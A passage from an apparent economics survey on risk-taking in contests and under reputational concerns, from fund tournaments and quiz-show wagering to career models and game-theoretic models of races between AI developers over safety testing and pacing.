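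Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, studied risk-taking on its own, using a model in which two players control how much the gap between them varies but not which way it moves on average. They proved that the contest has an equilibrium in which patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. In the working paper version (Cabral and Anderson, 2004), a player's payoff at each moment rises with the lead but stays within fixed limits, so a leader close to the upper limit has almost nothing to gain from a longer lead.

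The theorem is about patient players because an impatient player cares mainly about present profit, and so about how that profit changes with the size of the lead. If a two-step lead were far more than twice as profitable as a one-step lead, an impatient leader might gamble to get it.

Anderson and Cabral also give a condition under which both players take risks while neither is too far ahead, and one of them soon becomes dominant. The equation above suggests when this could happen, since a firm wants risk whenever it earns less now than it expects to earn on average. Suppose two firms with equally good products undercut each other until each earns $10 million a month, while a firm with a clear lead would earn $80 million and its rival nothing. A patient firm can expect to average about $40 million over the long run, so both firms want to break the tie even though either could lose. A firm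 with a very small lead would also want risk if it still earned less than its expected average.

### When the follower can give up

The followers in these two models never leave the race. If staying in costs money, a follower who is too far behind may do better to quit. Suppose the winner gets $100 million and the follower can spend $5 million on a last attempt to catch up. He needs at least a 5% chance of winning to justify the cost. If his possible results follow a bell curve, he gives up once the gap exceeds about 1.64 standard deviations of those results.

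The follower has to gamble for as long as he stays in the contest. The leader can make steady progress as well as he can, so a follower who plays safe will use up resources in a contest he is certain to lose. Americans call such a last desperate gamble a Hail Mary, after a long pass in football. If the gamble loses ground on average, the follower quits sooner but still does not play safe. For example, if it set him back by half a spread on average, he would quit when he was 1.14 spreads behind instead of 1.64.

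The leader may then take a risk to make the follower quit. If she leads by 1.5 spreads, she has a 93.3% chance of winning against his last attempt. Before that attempt, she can take a gamble with a 52% chance of lengthening her lead by a quarter of a spread and a 48% chance of shortening it by the same amount. If it works, he quits and she wins. If it fails, she still has an 89.4% chance. Her overall chance rises to 94.9%, so she takes the gamble. With a lead of only 0.75 spreads, the same gamble would lower her chance from 77.3% to 76.9%, because he would stay in whether it worked or not.

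In a contest that runs continuously, the leader never takes a gamble that loses ground on average, and always takes one whose average gain is large enough. If the average gain is small, she plays safe while her lead is small and gambles when the follower is close to quitting. This partly reverses Anderson and Cabral's theorem, in which the leader becomes more cautious as she gets further ahead.

The size and split of the prize can determine whether a follower stays in the race. Suppose a sponsor wants research finished as soon as possible. The leading firm has an 8% chance of finishing each month, the follower has a 2% chance, and each spends $3 million a month. With $100 million to give away, the sponsor should offer nearly equal prizes, with only slightly more for the winner. Each firm can then expect about $5 million a month (a 10% chance of $50 million) for as long as it stays in, so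 neither quits. With only $50 million, equal prizes would bring each firm about $2.5 million a month, which is less than it spends. The sponsor can't keep both firms in the race forever and should give everything to the winner, which makes it worthwhile for a follower to attempt a long shot from further behind.

### Contests with many players

A leader with several rivals has to finish ahead of whichever one is luckiest. In *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024) modeled fund managers of equal ability who compete for a single prize at the end of the year. Each can choose any level of risk up to a limit, at no cost. Halfway through the year, they see who is ahead and can change how much risk they take.

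With two funds, the leader should then take no risk, however small its lead. With three or more, it should avoid all risk only if its lead is large enough. The table assumes that the trailing funds are tied and take the maximum risk. It shows the lead relative to the spread of results each trailing fund could still have by the end of the year.

| Lead | Trailing funds | Leader's chance with no risk | Leader's chance with maximum risk |
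|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the spread | 1 | 60% | 57% |
| A quarter of the spread | 2 | 36% | 41% |
| A quarter of the spread | 10 | 0.6% | 13% |
| Equal to the spread | 1 | 84% | 76% |
| Equal to the spread | 2 | 71% | 63% |
| Equal to the spread | 10 | 18% | 32% |

Against two rivals, the leader should stop taking risks once her lead exceeds about half the spread. Against ten, even a lead equal to the whole spread is too small to play safe, because one of the ten will probably have a very good second half. Trailing funds should always take the maximum risk. So should every fund at the start of the year, because only the one that leads at the halfway point can lock in a lead.

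Chen and colleagues also found that trailing funds should avoid risks that the leader can easily share. If a trailing fund bet more heavily on the whole stock market, the leader could make the same bet and stay ahead, much as the leader in Cabral's model tries to take the same path as her rival.

Chen and colleagues tested the model on 58,419 annual records of stock funds from 1999 to 2022. They sorted the funds into 12 investment styles and treated each style in each year as a separate tournament. New money goes disproportionately to funds in the top fifth rather than to a single winner, so they counted that fifth as the leaders. Funds leading at the end of June then reduced the volatility of their returns by 0.42 percentage points more than funds in the middle did. When the comparison used only December as the final period, the difference was 0.82 points, as one would expect with less time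 left for anyone to catch up.

Funds with larger leads reduced their risk more, by about 0.63 points of volatility for each extra percentage point of return. In June, the median leader was 1.53 points above the cutoff for the top fifth, and a fund near the top was 3.35 points above it. The estimate therefore implies that the fund near the top cut its volatility by about 1.1 points more than the median leader, a modest difference given that the average fund's volatility was 20%.

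These results offer another explanation for an older finding. In 1996, Keith Brown, Van Harlow and Laura Starks found that losing funds took more risk than winning ones in the second half of the year, and concluded that losers were gambling to catch up. The same difference would appear if the losers kept their risk constant and the winners reduced theirs.

The trailing funds in the newer data reduced their volatility by 0.34 points more than the middle group did, and those furthest behind reduced it most, although under the model they should have taken as much risk as possible. Chen and colleagues suggest that career concerns could explain this, because managers with poor results may lose their jobs. That would fit Chevalier and Ellison's evidence on young managers, most of whom still had jobs to protect even after a bad year. A simpler explanation is that funds at both extremes got there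 by taking unusual risks in the first half and then went back to normal. Chen and colleagues reply that the size of the gap mattered more among leaders than among trailing funds, which is hard to explain if both groups were only returning to normal. A return to normal could still account for part of the reduction in each group.

### Leaders who bet too much

Boyle and Shapira (2012), in *The Liability of Leading*, found that leaders took too much risk in the Tournament of Champions of *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show. Before the last question of a game, each player decides how much of their score to bet on the answer. In the tournament's qualifying round, the winner of each game reaches the semifinals, and so do the four highest-scoring players who did not win. A leader with a good score therefore doesn't have to stay in the lead to go through.

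HuffPost Canada (2011) reported that the study used 55 games from 11 tournaments between 1990 and 2001. A player who finished with $8,000 without winning had an 80% chance of advancing, and one with $9,300 was nearly certain to advance. Contestants confirmed in interviews that they knew about these thresholds. More than half of the leaders nevertheless bet to win, and those who did were eliminated from the tournament 56% of the time. Among leaders who already had at least $9,300, 43% bet something.

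The last figure is the strongest evidence, because those leaders had almost nothing to gain. But a player with $12,000 could bet $2,000, answer wrongly and still have enough, so some of their bets may have been harmless. The 56% is harder to interpret without knowing how often the same players would have advanced with smaller bets. Some of them may have had such low scores that winning was their best chance of advancing.

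In one game from 2001, the leader, Michelle, had $7,800 and the player in second place, Ryan, had $7,000. She bet $6,201, enough to finish a dollar ahead if she was right and he doubled his score. He bet $1,000, which would have taken him to $8,000. Both answered wrongly, and he won with $6,000 to her $1,599. If she had bet $200, a correct answer would have given her the $8,000 she wanted, and a wrong one would have left her with $7,600, still ahead of his $6,000.

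Michelle's bet would have made sense in an ordinary game, in which only the winner comes back. If she bet nothing, Ryan could overtake her by betting $801 and answering correctly. But if he expected her large bet, he would have good reason to play safe. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, about IBM's quiz-playing computer, describes how a second-placed player with at least two thirds of the leader's score may improve his chances by betting nothing. He then wins whenever the leader bets enough to beat his doubled score and answers wrongly, whether or not he knows the answer. The usual roles are reversed because the follower could double his score, so the leader has to take a risk to protect her lead.

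Leaders who could qualify on their score did not need that defense. According to *The Liability of Leading*, leaders concentrate on staying in front, while followers' attention shifts between winning and surviving. The study attributes this partly to the positions' different mental demands and partly to what other people expect of leaders. Even these very experienced players rarely chose the best strategic bet, so some of the leaders' mistakes may have had little to do with leading. But Boyle told HuffPost Canada that excessive risks were much more common among leaders than among followers. If other people's expectations were part of the reason, some leaders may have been protecting their reputation as champions.

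### A long shot is weak evidence of career concerns

None of the models in this section depends on uncertainty about ability. In Cabral's example the ceramic determines the result, and Chen and colleagues assume that all managers are equally good. A follower would take the same long shots if everyone knew his exact ability, so his gambling is not by itself evidence of career concerns. The same is true of findings about AI developers, such as the link between falling behind and unsafe choices in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

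Comparing projects that differ only in how much they reveal about ability, as proposed earlier for cautious managers, would help here too. Suppose a drug company trails its rival and can either license an unproven compound or develop one in its own laboratory, at the same cost and with the same chance of catching up. A head of research who cares only about the race has no reason to prefer either option.

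If a follower copies a leader's risky choice when he had an alternative that was nearly as good, the race alone is a poor explanation. Cabral's follower avoids the leader's path because he stays behind if they are both right. A follower who copies may think the leader knows something he doesn't, or he may be worried about what an evaluator will think if he fails alone. Scharfstein and Stein's second manager copies the first for the latter reason, since being wrong together does him little harm.

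## 2015 to 2026: when the same concern for reputation produces caution and when recklessness

Competitors in a race may take long shots even if everyone knows exactly how able they are. When evaluators are still judging ability, concern for reputation can make people either too cautious or too bold. In recent models, which of these happens depends largely on what people know about themselves and how much of their decisions evaluators can see.

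### When people know their own ability

In Holmström's model, the manager knows her project's quality but not her own ability. Chen examined what happens when she knows both. In Chen's model, the manager chooses between a safe project and a risky one, whose chance of success depends on her ability and the project's quality. Employers see which project she chooses and how it turns out, but not her ability or the project's quality. She cares about the financial return as well as her reputation.

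Suppose 100 talented managers and 100 others can each launch a product. A launch gains $1 million if it succeeds and loses $1 million if it fails, so their companies want a launch only if it is more likely to succeed than fail. Both groups get projects of the same quality, but talented managers are more likely to make them succeed.

| Chance that the launch succeeds | Talented managers | Other managers |
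|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 40 |
| 40% | 20 | 30 |
| 60% | 30 | 20 |
| 80% | 40 | 10 |

If everyone followed the companies' wishes, 70 talented managers and 30 others would launch. Fifty talented managers and 20 others would succeed, so a manager who succeeded would have a reputation of 0.71. Twenty talented managers and 10 others would fail, so a manager who failed would have a reputation of 0.67. Only 30 of the 100 managers who held back would be talented, so their reputation would be 0.30. Managers would therefore have a much better reputation if they launched and failed than if they didn't launch.

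A manager with a 40% chance of success would therefore want to launch as well. Launching would raise her expected reputation by 0.39 but cost her company an average of $0.2 million. If managers cared only about their reputations, and employers took holding back as a sign of a poor project, all 200 would launch. The companies' expected total earnings would then be zero instead of $40 million.

Chen proved that a manager who takes the risk and fails has a better reputation than one who plays safe, as long as the ratio of talented managers to others keeps rising with the chance of success, as it does in the table. Managers with the same chance of success face the same gamble, whatever their ability, so they make the same decision. A project that fails was probably one of the weaker ones worth launching, but the projects that managers held back were weaker still. Talent is therefore more common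 among managers who launched and failed than among those who never launched.

Both results of launching are better for the manager than holding back, so she has a career reason to launch whatever the curvature of her payoff, even if she dreads a bad reputation.

Holmström's reason for caution still applies in this example, but it is tiny. A manager with a 60% chance of success is less likely to succeed than the average manager who launches, whose chance is 70%, so she expects a reputation of 0.695 instead of 0.70. In Holmström's example, such a loss was enough to stop her because observers learned nothing about talent from the decision itself, so holding back left her reputation unchanged, but here it would cut her reputation from 0.5 to 0.30.

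Proof of a project's quality helps only if managers don't know their own ability. Chen found that these managers reveal the project's quality and then make the best decision for the company. As in Holmström's example, a manager with a linear payoff has no reason to avoid a good launch once employers know the odds. But managers who know their ability still take too many risks. Suppose everyone can see that a project would succeed 60% of the time under a talented manager and 40% of the time under anyone else. The company wants only talented managers to launch. But if only they did, launching would prove a manager's talent, so the others would launch too.

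Chen suggests that people are less likely to know their own ability better than others do if their employer monitors them closely, and more likely to if they are self-employed or have years of experience. People might therefore become bolder as their careers progress. The younger fund managers in Chevalier and Ellison's study did take less risk than older ones, but they were also more likely to lose their positions, which is enough to explain the difference.

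The pressure to take risks also depends on employers noticing when a manager holds back. Suppose another 800 managers, half of them talented, have no project to launch, and employers can't tell them apart from managers who chose not to launch one. Holding back would then leave a manager with a reputation of 0.48. The manager with a 40% chance of success would gain only 0.21 in reputation by launching, rather than 0.39.

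The kind of ability employers look for also matters. Chen's talented managers are better at making a project succeed, while good managers in Caruana and Celentani's model are better at foreseeing whether it will. Only a good manager ever has a sound reason to turn down an investment, so turning one down suggests ability. Bad managers then refuse investments they should make, even though they know by then that they are bad. Private knowledge of one's ability can therefore lead to caution when that ability is judgment.

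### When success and failure are equally visible

The 2025 preprint *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* describes a case in which reputation causes no caution. The safe action reveals nothing about ability, successes and failures are equally likely to stay on the record, and the decision-maker's payoff is linear in her reputation. She therefore cares only about her average reputation, which is the same whether she takes the safe action or the risky one, by the martingale property in the first section.

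However, the calculation uses the public estimate of the expert's ability and leaves out what she privately knows about the project. Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich show in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, a preprint revised in 2026, that this knowledge makes her cautious again even with a linear payoff. An adviser who is only just willing to recommend a project is less confident than the average adviser who recommends one, so she expects to lose reputation, much as Holmström's manager did.

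*Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* also claims that caution grows with reputation when the payoff is concave. Its proof shows only that a concave payoff makes a risk unattractive, not that the risk becomes less attractive as reputation rises. The product launch in the first section is a counterexample, since with a concave payoff it hurt a manager with a reputation of 0.95 only a twentieth as much as one with a reputation of 0.5.

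The preprint mainly proposes making failures more visible. Whether this would encourage risk-taking depends on what happens to people whose failures disappear from the record. The same launch has a 60% chance of raising the manager's reputation from 0.5 to 0.67 and a 40% chance of lowering it to 0.25. Suppose every success stays on the record and every failure disappears.

In the preprint's model, a result that vanishes is worth nothing to the expert. Launching would then bring her an average of 0.4 and holding back would bring 0.5, so she would hold back. But if evaluators forgot about a failed launch and still rated her at 0.5, launching would bring an average of 0.6, and she would launch even at a loss to the company. If they remembered the launch and inferred from the silence that it had failed, the average would be 0.5, and she would be indifferent.

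The preprint's assumption suits its main example, scientific research, where a laboratory gets little credit for a result it never publishes. Some journals offer Registered Reports, which they accept based on the study's plan, before anyone knows the result. The preprint predicts that researchers with the best reputations will respond by increasing their share of risky studies the most, and that fewer of those studies will succeed. In a company where people can hide their failures without consequences for themselves, making failures more visible should instead discourage risk.

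### Whether caution grows with standing

Senior experts often seem to play safe. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, another preprint, worked out when their standing would cause this. In the model, an expert privately estimates the chance that a risky option will succeed. She recommends it if her estimate is at least

loss after a failure/(gain after a success + bonus for success + loss after a failure).

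The gain from a success and the loss from a failure are changes in the value of her reputation. As her reputation improves, she becomes more cautious if the loss grows relative to the gain. This happens with the product launch if the payoff is linear and there is no bonus.

| Reputation before the launch | Gain after a success | Loss after a failure | Chance of success she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
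| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 72% |

An expert improves her reputation on average only if her chance of success is higher than evaluators expect from someone of her standing. They expect more from experts they already admire, so those experts need a higher chance of success.

The pattern reverses, with high-status experts taking more risk, if the gain from success rises fast enough with reputation. Lukyanov and Vlasova acknowledge this kind of exception. Suppose an expert receives a prize worth 0.5 once her reputation passes 0.85. An expert who starts at 0.5 can't win it with one success, so she still needs a 60% chance of success to recommend the launch. An expert who starts at 0.8 would reach 0.89 and win the prize, so she would recommend the launch with only a 28% chance.

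They attribute caution partly to organizations accepting more of a senior expert's risky advice, which makes her failures more visible. But the acceptance rate cancels out of their formula, because it changes the chance of a gain and the chance of a loss in the same proportion. The formula also treats the reputations that follow success and failure as fixed, when they depend on which projects experts choose to recommend. With a linear payoff and no bonus, Holmström's unraveling would then leave the experts recommending nothing.

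Lukyanov and Vlasova predict that senior experts will recommend risks less often and succeed more often when they do. A higher success rate would be weak evidence for their model, because able people are more likely both to become senior and to succeed. Some of the earlier evidence suggests the opposite of the first prediction. College football coaches in line for promotion were bolder, and stock analysts herded less after winning an award. Neither group was giving the kind of advice the model describes, but both results suggest that a good reputation can also free people to take risks.

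### How the mix of able and less able people matters

Evaluators can see the risks that Chen's managers take. When evaluators see only the result, their opinion of a manager depends on who else could have produced the same result.

Degeorge and colleagues give an example in which half of all firms are good and half are bad. Each manager knows which kind she runs and will sell the firm after reporting one year's earnings. If she plays safe, a good firm earns 3 and a bad firm earns 2. If she takes a risk, the firm may earn one more or one less.

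| Earnings after taking the risk | Good firm | Bad firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 21% |
| 2 | 19% | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 19% |
| 4 | 21% | 0% |

The risk raises a good firm's average earnings by 0.02 and lowers a bad firm's by the same amount, so only good firms should take it, but in equilibrium only bad firms do. Good firms play safe and always earn 3, while bad firms gamble and earn 3 only 19% of the time. Investors who see earnings of 3 therefore think the firm has a 0.84 chance of being good. If a good firm gambled, its average reputation would fall to 0.71, because it would sometimes earn 2 and be taken for a bad firm. A bad firm gets an average reputation of 0.16 by gambling, whereas if it played safe it would always earn 2 and reveal that it is bad.

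Now suppose that only one firm in ten is good. Because many more bad firms are gambling, investors would think that a firm earning 3 has only a 37% chance of being good. A good firm could raise its average reputation to 43% by gambling, because only a good firm can earn 4. Both kinds of firm then gamble, and Degeorge and colleagues show that this is the only equilibrium.

They also calculated what happens when firms can choose any level of risk. If good and bad firms are fairly similar, both take extra risk where good firms are scarce and play safe where they are plentiful. A bad firm surrounded by good ones has little reason to gamble, since investors will probably mistake it for a good one anyway. When the two kinds are equally common, good firms reduce their risk and bad firms increase theirs. Bad firms gamble less once the gap in quality is so wide that even a lucky bad firm couldn't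 pass for a good one.

These results differ from Chen's even though managers know their own quality in both models. In Chen's model, people see a manager take the risk and treat it as a sign of confidence. In this model, nobody sees the risk, so gambling can't signal confidence and may only make a good firm harder to recognize.

Degeorge and colleagues tested the equal-numbers case on 2,462 American firms from 1975 to 1998. As they predicted, firms that investors valued more highly relative to their assets usually had steadier earnings. The correlation between valuation and earnings variability was −0.34 to −0.41 in one group of manufacturers, depending on the measure of earnings, but close to zero among transport, communications and utility firms.

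This supports the theory only indirectly. The study measured variability relative to average earnings, so a more profitable firm could look steadier while taking the same risks. Investors may also pay more for a firm because its earnings are steady. The study also assumed that good and bad firms were about equally common, and did not test the theory's most distinctive prediction, that behavior changes where one kind is rare.

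### Paying people after a failure

An employer whose advisers are too cautious could reward success or soften the effects of failure. Lukyanov and colleagues found that softening failure is cheaper, even if the advisers don't mind risk. Suppose an adviser thinks a project has a 50% chance of success and will recommend it only if she expects to receive another $1,000 on average. The employer could either promise her $2,000 if the project succeeds or promise her $2,000 if it fails. But the employer has to make the same promise to every adviser, and most of those who recommend projects are more confident than she is. If 65% of recommended projects succeed, the success bonus costs an average of $1,300 per recommendation and the failure payment costs $700.

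A promise that the adviser will keep her job if the project fails would work as well as cash, provided she believes it. If the employer can't offer enough protection, perhaps because rewarding failure looks bad, it should offer as much as it can and make up the rest with a success bonus.

However, the company shouldn't try to remove all the caution. A project that is barely worth doing earns almost nothing, so the company loses little by missing it, and accepting a slightly stricter standard lets it pay advisers less. In the preprint's numerical example, the company would like advisers to recommend any project with at least a 50% chance of success. Left alone, they require 52.5%, and the best contract lowers this only to 50.8%.

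Keeping vetoes secret can also make advisers bolder. If outsiders learn that an internal reviewer has vetoed a bad project, the veto harms the adviser's reputation as much as a failed launch would, but it harms her less if they can't distinguish it from a decision to play safe. In the same example, a secret reviewer who catches 5% of bad projects is enough to bring advisers to the 50.8% standard without any payment, and one who catches more would make them bolder still.

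Like the insurance that Holmström and Ricart i Costa proposed, payments for failure correct the caution of people who don't know their own ability. They would make Chen's managers more reckless, because those managers already prefer a failed launch to no launch. The payments could also tempt people to neglect a project after recommending it, a possibility the model leaves out.

An approval committee is a better remedy when experts make too many risky proposals. In Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, blocking some of these proposals reduces the number that go ahead but doesn't change experts' willingness to make them. However, evaluators take longer to find out which experts are able.

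### Paying for the decision as well as the result

Caruana and Celentani considered firms that can pay managers for their decisions as well as the results. Such pay is meant to stop bad managers from refusing investments in order to look like good managers. In their example, an investment costs 1 and has a 60% chance of returning 2, so a manager who can't foresee the result should invest.

Suppose all managers do what is best for the firm, so that only good managers ever refuse to invest. A bad manager could then pass for a good one by refusing, but if he invested, he would have a 40% chance of failing and revealing that he is bad. If his reputation is 0.42, refusing is worth about 0.2 more to him in future pay than investing. The firm can cancel this advantage by paying 0.2 to managers who invest, whether or not the investment succeeds, and nothing to those who refuse. Given what a manager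 with this reputation is worth to the firm, 0.2 is the most it can afford to pay.

A manager with a better reputation is worth more to the firm and has less to gain by pretending, so the firm can pay enough to correct his decisions completely. If his reputation is below 0.42, the firm can't afford the full payment, and some bad managers still refuse. Below about 0.18, the firm pays nothing and every manager invests, including good managers who know the investment will fail.

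For managers with reputations above 0.42, the steadiest contract pays most after a failure, less after a success and least for refusing to invest. But paying too much for failure would lead good managers to make investments they expect to fail. A good manager who foresees a failure can expect future pay of about 0.4 if he refuses and nothing if he invests, so he would invest if the firm paid over 0.4 more for a failure than for a refusal.

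Such contracts may help explain Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy's 1992 finding that the pay of American chief executives depends more on company results as they approach retirement. In Caruana and Celentani's model, only managers with careers ahead of them need generous pay after poor results. But Gibbons and Murphy explained the pattern more simply, by arguing that bonuses have to replace career incentives as those fade.

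### Guaranteeing a job or ending it

The remedies described so far leave the evaluator free to dismiss people, but another option is to change the terms of dismissal. In a draft paper, *Why do experts give simple advice?*, Davies (2022) studied experts who can either recommend an action outright or name a condition under which to take it. Conditional advice is more accurate if the expert is competent, but it also shows whether he is competent.

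Suppose a competent expert's conditional advice is right 70% of the time, while simple advice, or any advice from an incompetent expert, is right half the time. The client will keep the expert if his reputation stays at 0.5 or above, and the expert values keeping the job as much as being right once. An expert with a reputation between 0.5 and 0.625 gives simple advice, because it reveals nothing about his competence, whereas he would lose the job if his conditional advice turned out wrong. An expert with a reputation of 0.625 or more gives the more accurate conditional advice, because he would keep the job even after a mistake. An expert below 0.5 also gives conditional advice, because he would lose the job if he revealed nothing.

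Davies points out that the client can get conditional advice from every expert by setting the bar for keeping him either so low that he is sure to stay or so high that he is sure to go. Setting it that high amounts to hiring him for a single term. Either change would also remove the incentive for experts below the bar to take long shots.

A guaranteed job protects incompetent experts as well as timid ones. A single term gives the expert no career reason to make an effort, like Holmström's manager in her last year, and it won't make him less cautious if future clients are watching. It also won't prevent long shots if everyone knows that a spectacular success could earn an extension, because the expert then has a threshold to reach again.

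### From conditions to behavior

Choosing a remedy therefore requires knowing whether concern for reputation is encouraging caution or recklessness. Several conditions usually apply at once, and they can conflict. For example, curvature matters when people and evaluators are equally unsure about ability, but in Chen's model it can't reverse the pressure on people who know their own ability and take risks in public. The table covers each condition separately.

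| Condition | Situation | Predicted pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of own ability | Nobody knows it, and only the person choosing knows the project's prospects | Caution |
| Knowledge of own ability | The person knows it, ability makes success more likely, and evaluators see her choice | Too much risk |
| Knowledge of own ability | The person knows it, evaluators see only results, and able and less able people are about equally common | Able people play safe and less able people gamble |
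| Curvature of the payoff | Concave | Caution |
| Curvature of the payoff | Linear, with shared information and equal visibility | No effect on risk |
| Curvature of the payoff | Convex | More risk |
| Visibility | Evaluators see failures but not missed opportunities | Caution, if people don't know their own ability |
| Visibility | Evaluators see successes and overlook failures | Too much risk |
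| Distance from the dismissal threshold | Far above | Little effect on risk |
| Distance from the dismissal threshold | Just above | Caution |
| Distance from the dismissal threshold | Below | Long shots, even at a loss on average |
| Quality of the benchmark | Accurate for the industry standard and poor for anything else | People who are good enough conform, and those who would fail an accurate comparison depart from the standard |
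| Quality of the benchmark | Able people tend to make the same mistakes | Copying, even against private information |

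## 2016 to 2026: models and experiments on races between AI developers

The managers and advisers described so far take or avoid risks partly because an evaluator is still judging their ability. Economists who model races between AI developers usually leave out this evaluator. The developers in these models may be unsure how capable a rival is, but they can't gain or lose a reputation for ability. They care about winning, earning profits and avoiding a disaster. Being ahead or behind still affects how fast they go and how much care they take.

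### Cutting safety to stay in front

The usual starting point is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled how wanting to finish first can lead AI developers to neglect safety. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes their model as a static race, in which developers choose once how much safety to sacrifice for speed and can't respond to one another later.

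An example with invented figures shows why a race of this kind can become more dangerous as the gap narrows. Two companies each plan ten months of safety testing before they release a powerful system. Each month of testing a company skips brings its release forward by a month and adds five percentage points to the chance that its system causes a disaster. A disaster would ruin both companies. The first company to release takes the whole market.

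Suppose the leader is six months ahead. The follower can gain at most ten months by skipping all its tests. If a tie goes to the leader, it can guarantee a win by skipping four months of its own tests, which creates a 20% risk of disaster. With a two-month lead, it has to skip eight months of tests, and the risk is 40%. If the companies are level, both skip all their tests and the risk is 50%. A leader that is ten months ahead can complete all its tests.

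The follower is willing to skip every safety precaution because an even chance of winning the market is better than certain defeat. The leader wins the race, so the follower's own system causes no disaster, and the follower does harm only by making the leader less careful.

How much the companies mind losing also matters. Suppose the loser would still earn 90% as much as the winner, provided there was no disaster. A follower two months behind could overtake a fully tested rival only by skipping more than two months of tests, which would leave it with slightly less than a 90% chance of the winner's profits. It would get 90% of those profits for certain if it lost, so it has no reason to overtake, and the leader has no reason to skip any tests.

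### A leader that waits and a follower that races

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two firms interested only in profit would slow development this way without a government forcing them.

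In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to racing as fast as possible. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than a racing firm's technology. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm is above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any moment. The risk depends only on how far the more advanced firm is above the threshold.

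Suppose a firm's profits grow by 20% a year if it races while its rival stands still, shrink by 10% a year if it stands still while its rival races, and grow by 10% a year if both race. The safety threshold rises at half of racing speed, so if both firms stay at the threshold, their profits grow by 5% a year and there is no risk. The yearly risk is the same at any distance above the threshold, and the firms discount future profits by 15% a year. The table gives the value of each course of action to a firm, in years of its present profit, when both firms start at the threshold.

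| Yearly risk above the threshold | Both race | Both keep pace with safety | Course that can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Racing |
| 8% | 7.7 | 10 | Either |
| 12% | 5.9 | 10 | Keeping pace |

The two points at which behavior changes are

lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β) and upper cutoff = (1 − g)α.

g is the speed of safety as a share of racing speed, α is the profit growth a firm gains by racing, and β is the profit growth it loses when its rival races. With these figures, the cutoffs are 5% and 10% a year. When the risk rises with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace that rising risk with the constant risk that would make racing equally valuable.

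When the risk is below 5%, racing together is worth more to the firms than keeping to the pace of safety together. Either firm can secure at least that higher value by racing, whatever its rival does, so restraint can't last. When the risk is above 10%, racing can't last, because a leader is better off slowing to the pace of safety even if its rival keeps racing. It gives up ten points of profit growth but avoids a greater risk.

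Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off if both paced, but each will race if it expects the other to race regardless. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival draws level. Slowing down is worthwhile if the rival would then pace too. But if the rival would keep racing, the leader would give up its lead for only a short period of safety, so it races from the start.

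When the firms can sustain restraint, the follower always races until it catches up. The leader may race a little further, then stops until safety or the follower reaches it. Suppose the yearly risk is 8%, the leader is six months of full-speed work above the threshold, and the follower is nine months of full-speed work behind the leader. The leader does best to stop at once. The follower catches up after nine months, both wait another three months for safety to catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety does.

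The 8% risk lasts all that year because the leader's existing technology is already above the threshold. The follower's racing doesn't add to the risk, because in this model a follower becomes dangerous only once it catches up and could push the frontier forward.

In Anderson and Cabral's theorem, leaders also play safe and followers take risks, but for a different reason. Their leader has little to gain from a longer lead. Fudenberg and Koh's leader would keep earning more from a longer lead, but it stops because it is the only firm that can limit the risk by holding back. Fudenberg and Koh's follower moves fast, but that does not mean it is reckless.

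This result depends on the assumption that one safety threshold applies to both firms. A real follower might have weaker safeguards than the leader, so its haste could cause serious harm long before its system became as capable as the leader's.

A leader's willingness to wait also has limits. In the example with an 8% risk, firms that are level will wait up to about 2.3 years for safety to catch up. If it would take longer, they prefer to race on, because they would lose too much growth and face too much risk while waiting. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. If safety advanced at 80% of racing speed, the cutoffs would fall from 5% to 2% and from 10% to 4%.

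### Hidden progress and distrust

A firm can restrain its rival by threatening to race if the rival does, but only if it can see what the rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also considered firms that can keep new technology secret until they deploy it. A firm could then race for months before its rival found out, and would have a lasting lead by the time the rival responded.

With the growth rates above and a yearly risk of 6%, pacing lasts only if firms deploy their technology within about two years of developing it. With a risk of 8%, secret racing is less attractive, so the limit rises to about eight years. These periods are long because profits in the example grow slowly. If profits and risks changed ten times as fast, two years would become about two and a half months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company could report progress before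 deployment and so remove much of the temptation to race secretly.

*Racing to Ruin*, their earlier paper, shows that visibility alone does not lead firms to the best result. In its model, a firm that stops can never start again, and the danger comes from developing more advanced technology, so it ends when both firms have stopped. If the yearly risk rises as the technology advances and the growth rates are the same as before, the firms would do best to stop together when the risk reaches 10%, because profits grow by only 10% a year when both advance.

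But if one firm stopped at that point, its rival could raise its profits by 20% a year and would go on alone until the risk reached 20%. The firm that stopped would lose business and still be exposed to its rival's risk. With these figures, the more advanced firm therefore always continues until the risk reaches 20%, even though each firm sees immediately when the other stops.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster strikes. At moderate levels of suspicion, learning more quickly that a rival has stopped can worsen outcomes before improving them, because each firm becomes more willing to wait for the other to stop first. This is close to the subject of reputation, but the firms doubt each other's rationality rather than ability.

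### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

Developers may go too fast because they want to win, or because each bears only part of the danger it creates for everyone. Gan (2026) tried to separate these two causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers the period in which AI advances from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing human scientists in every field. Three competing labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served the labs' joint interests would lengthen it to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%.

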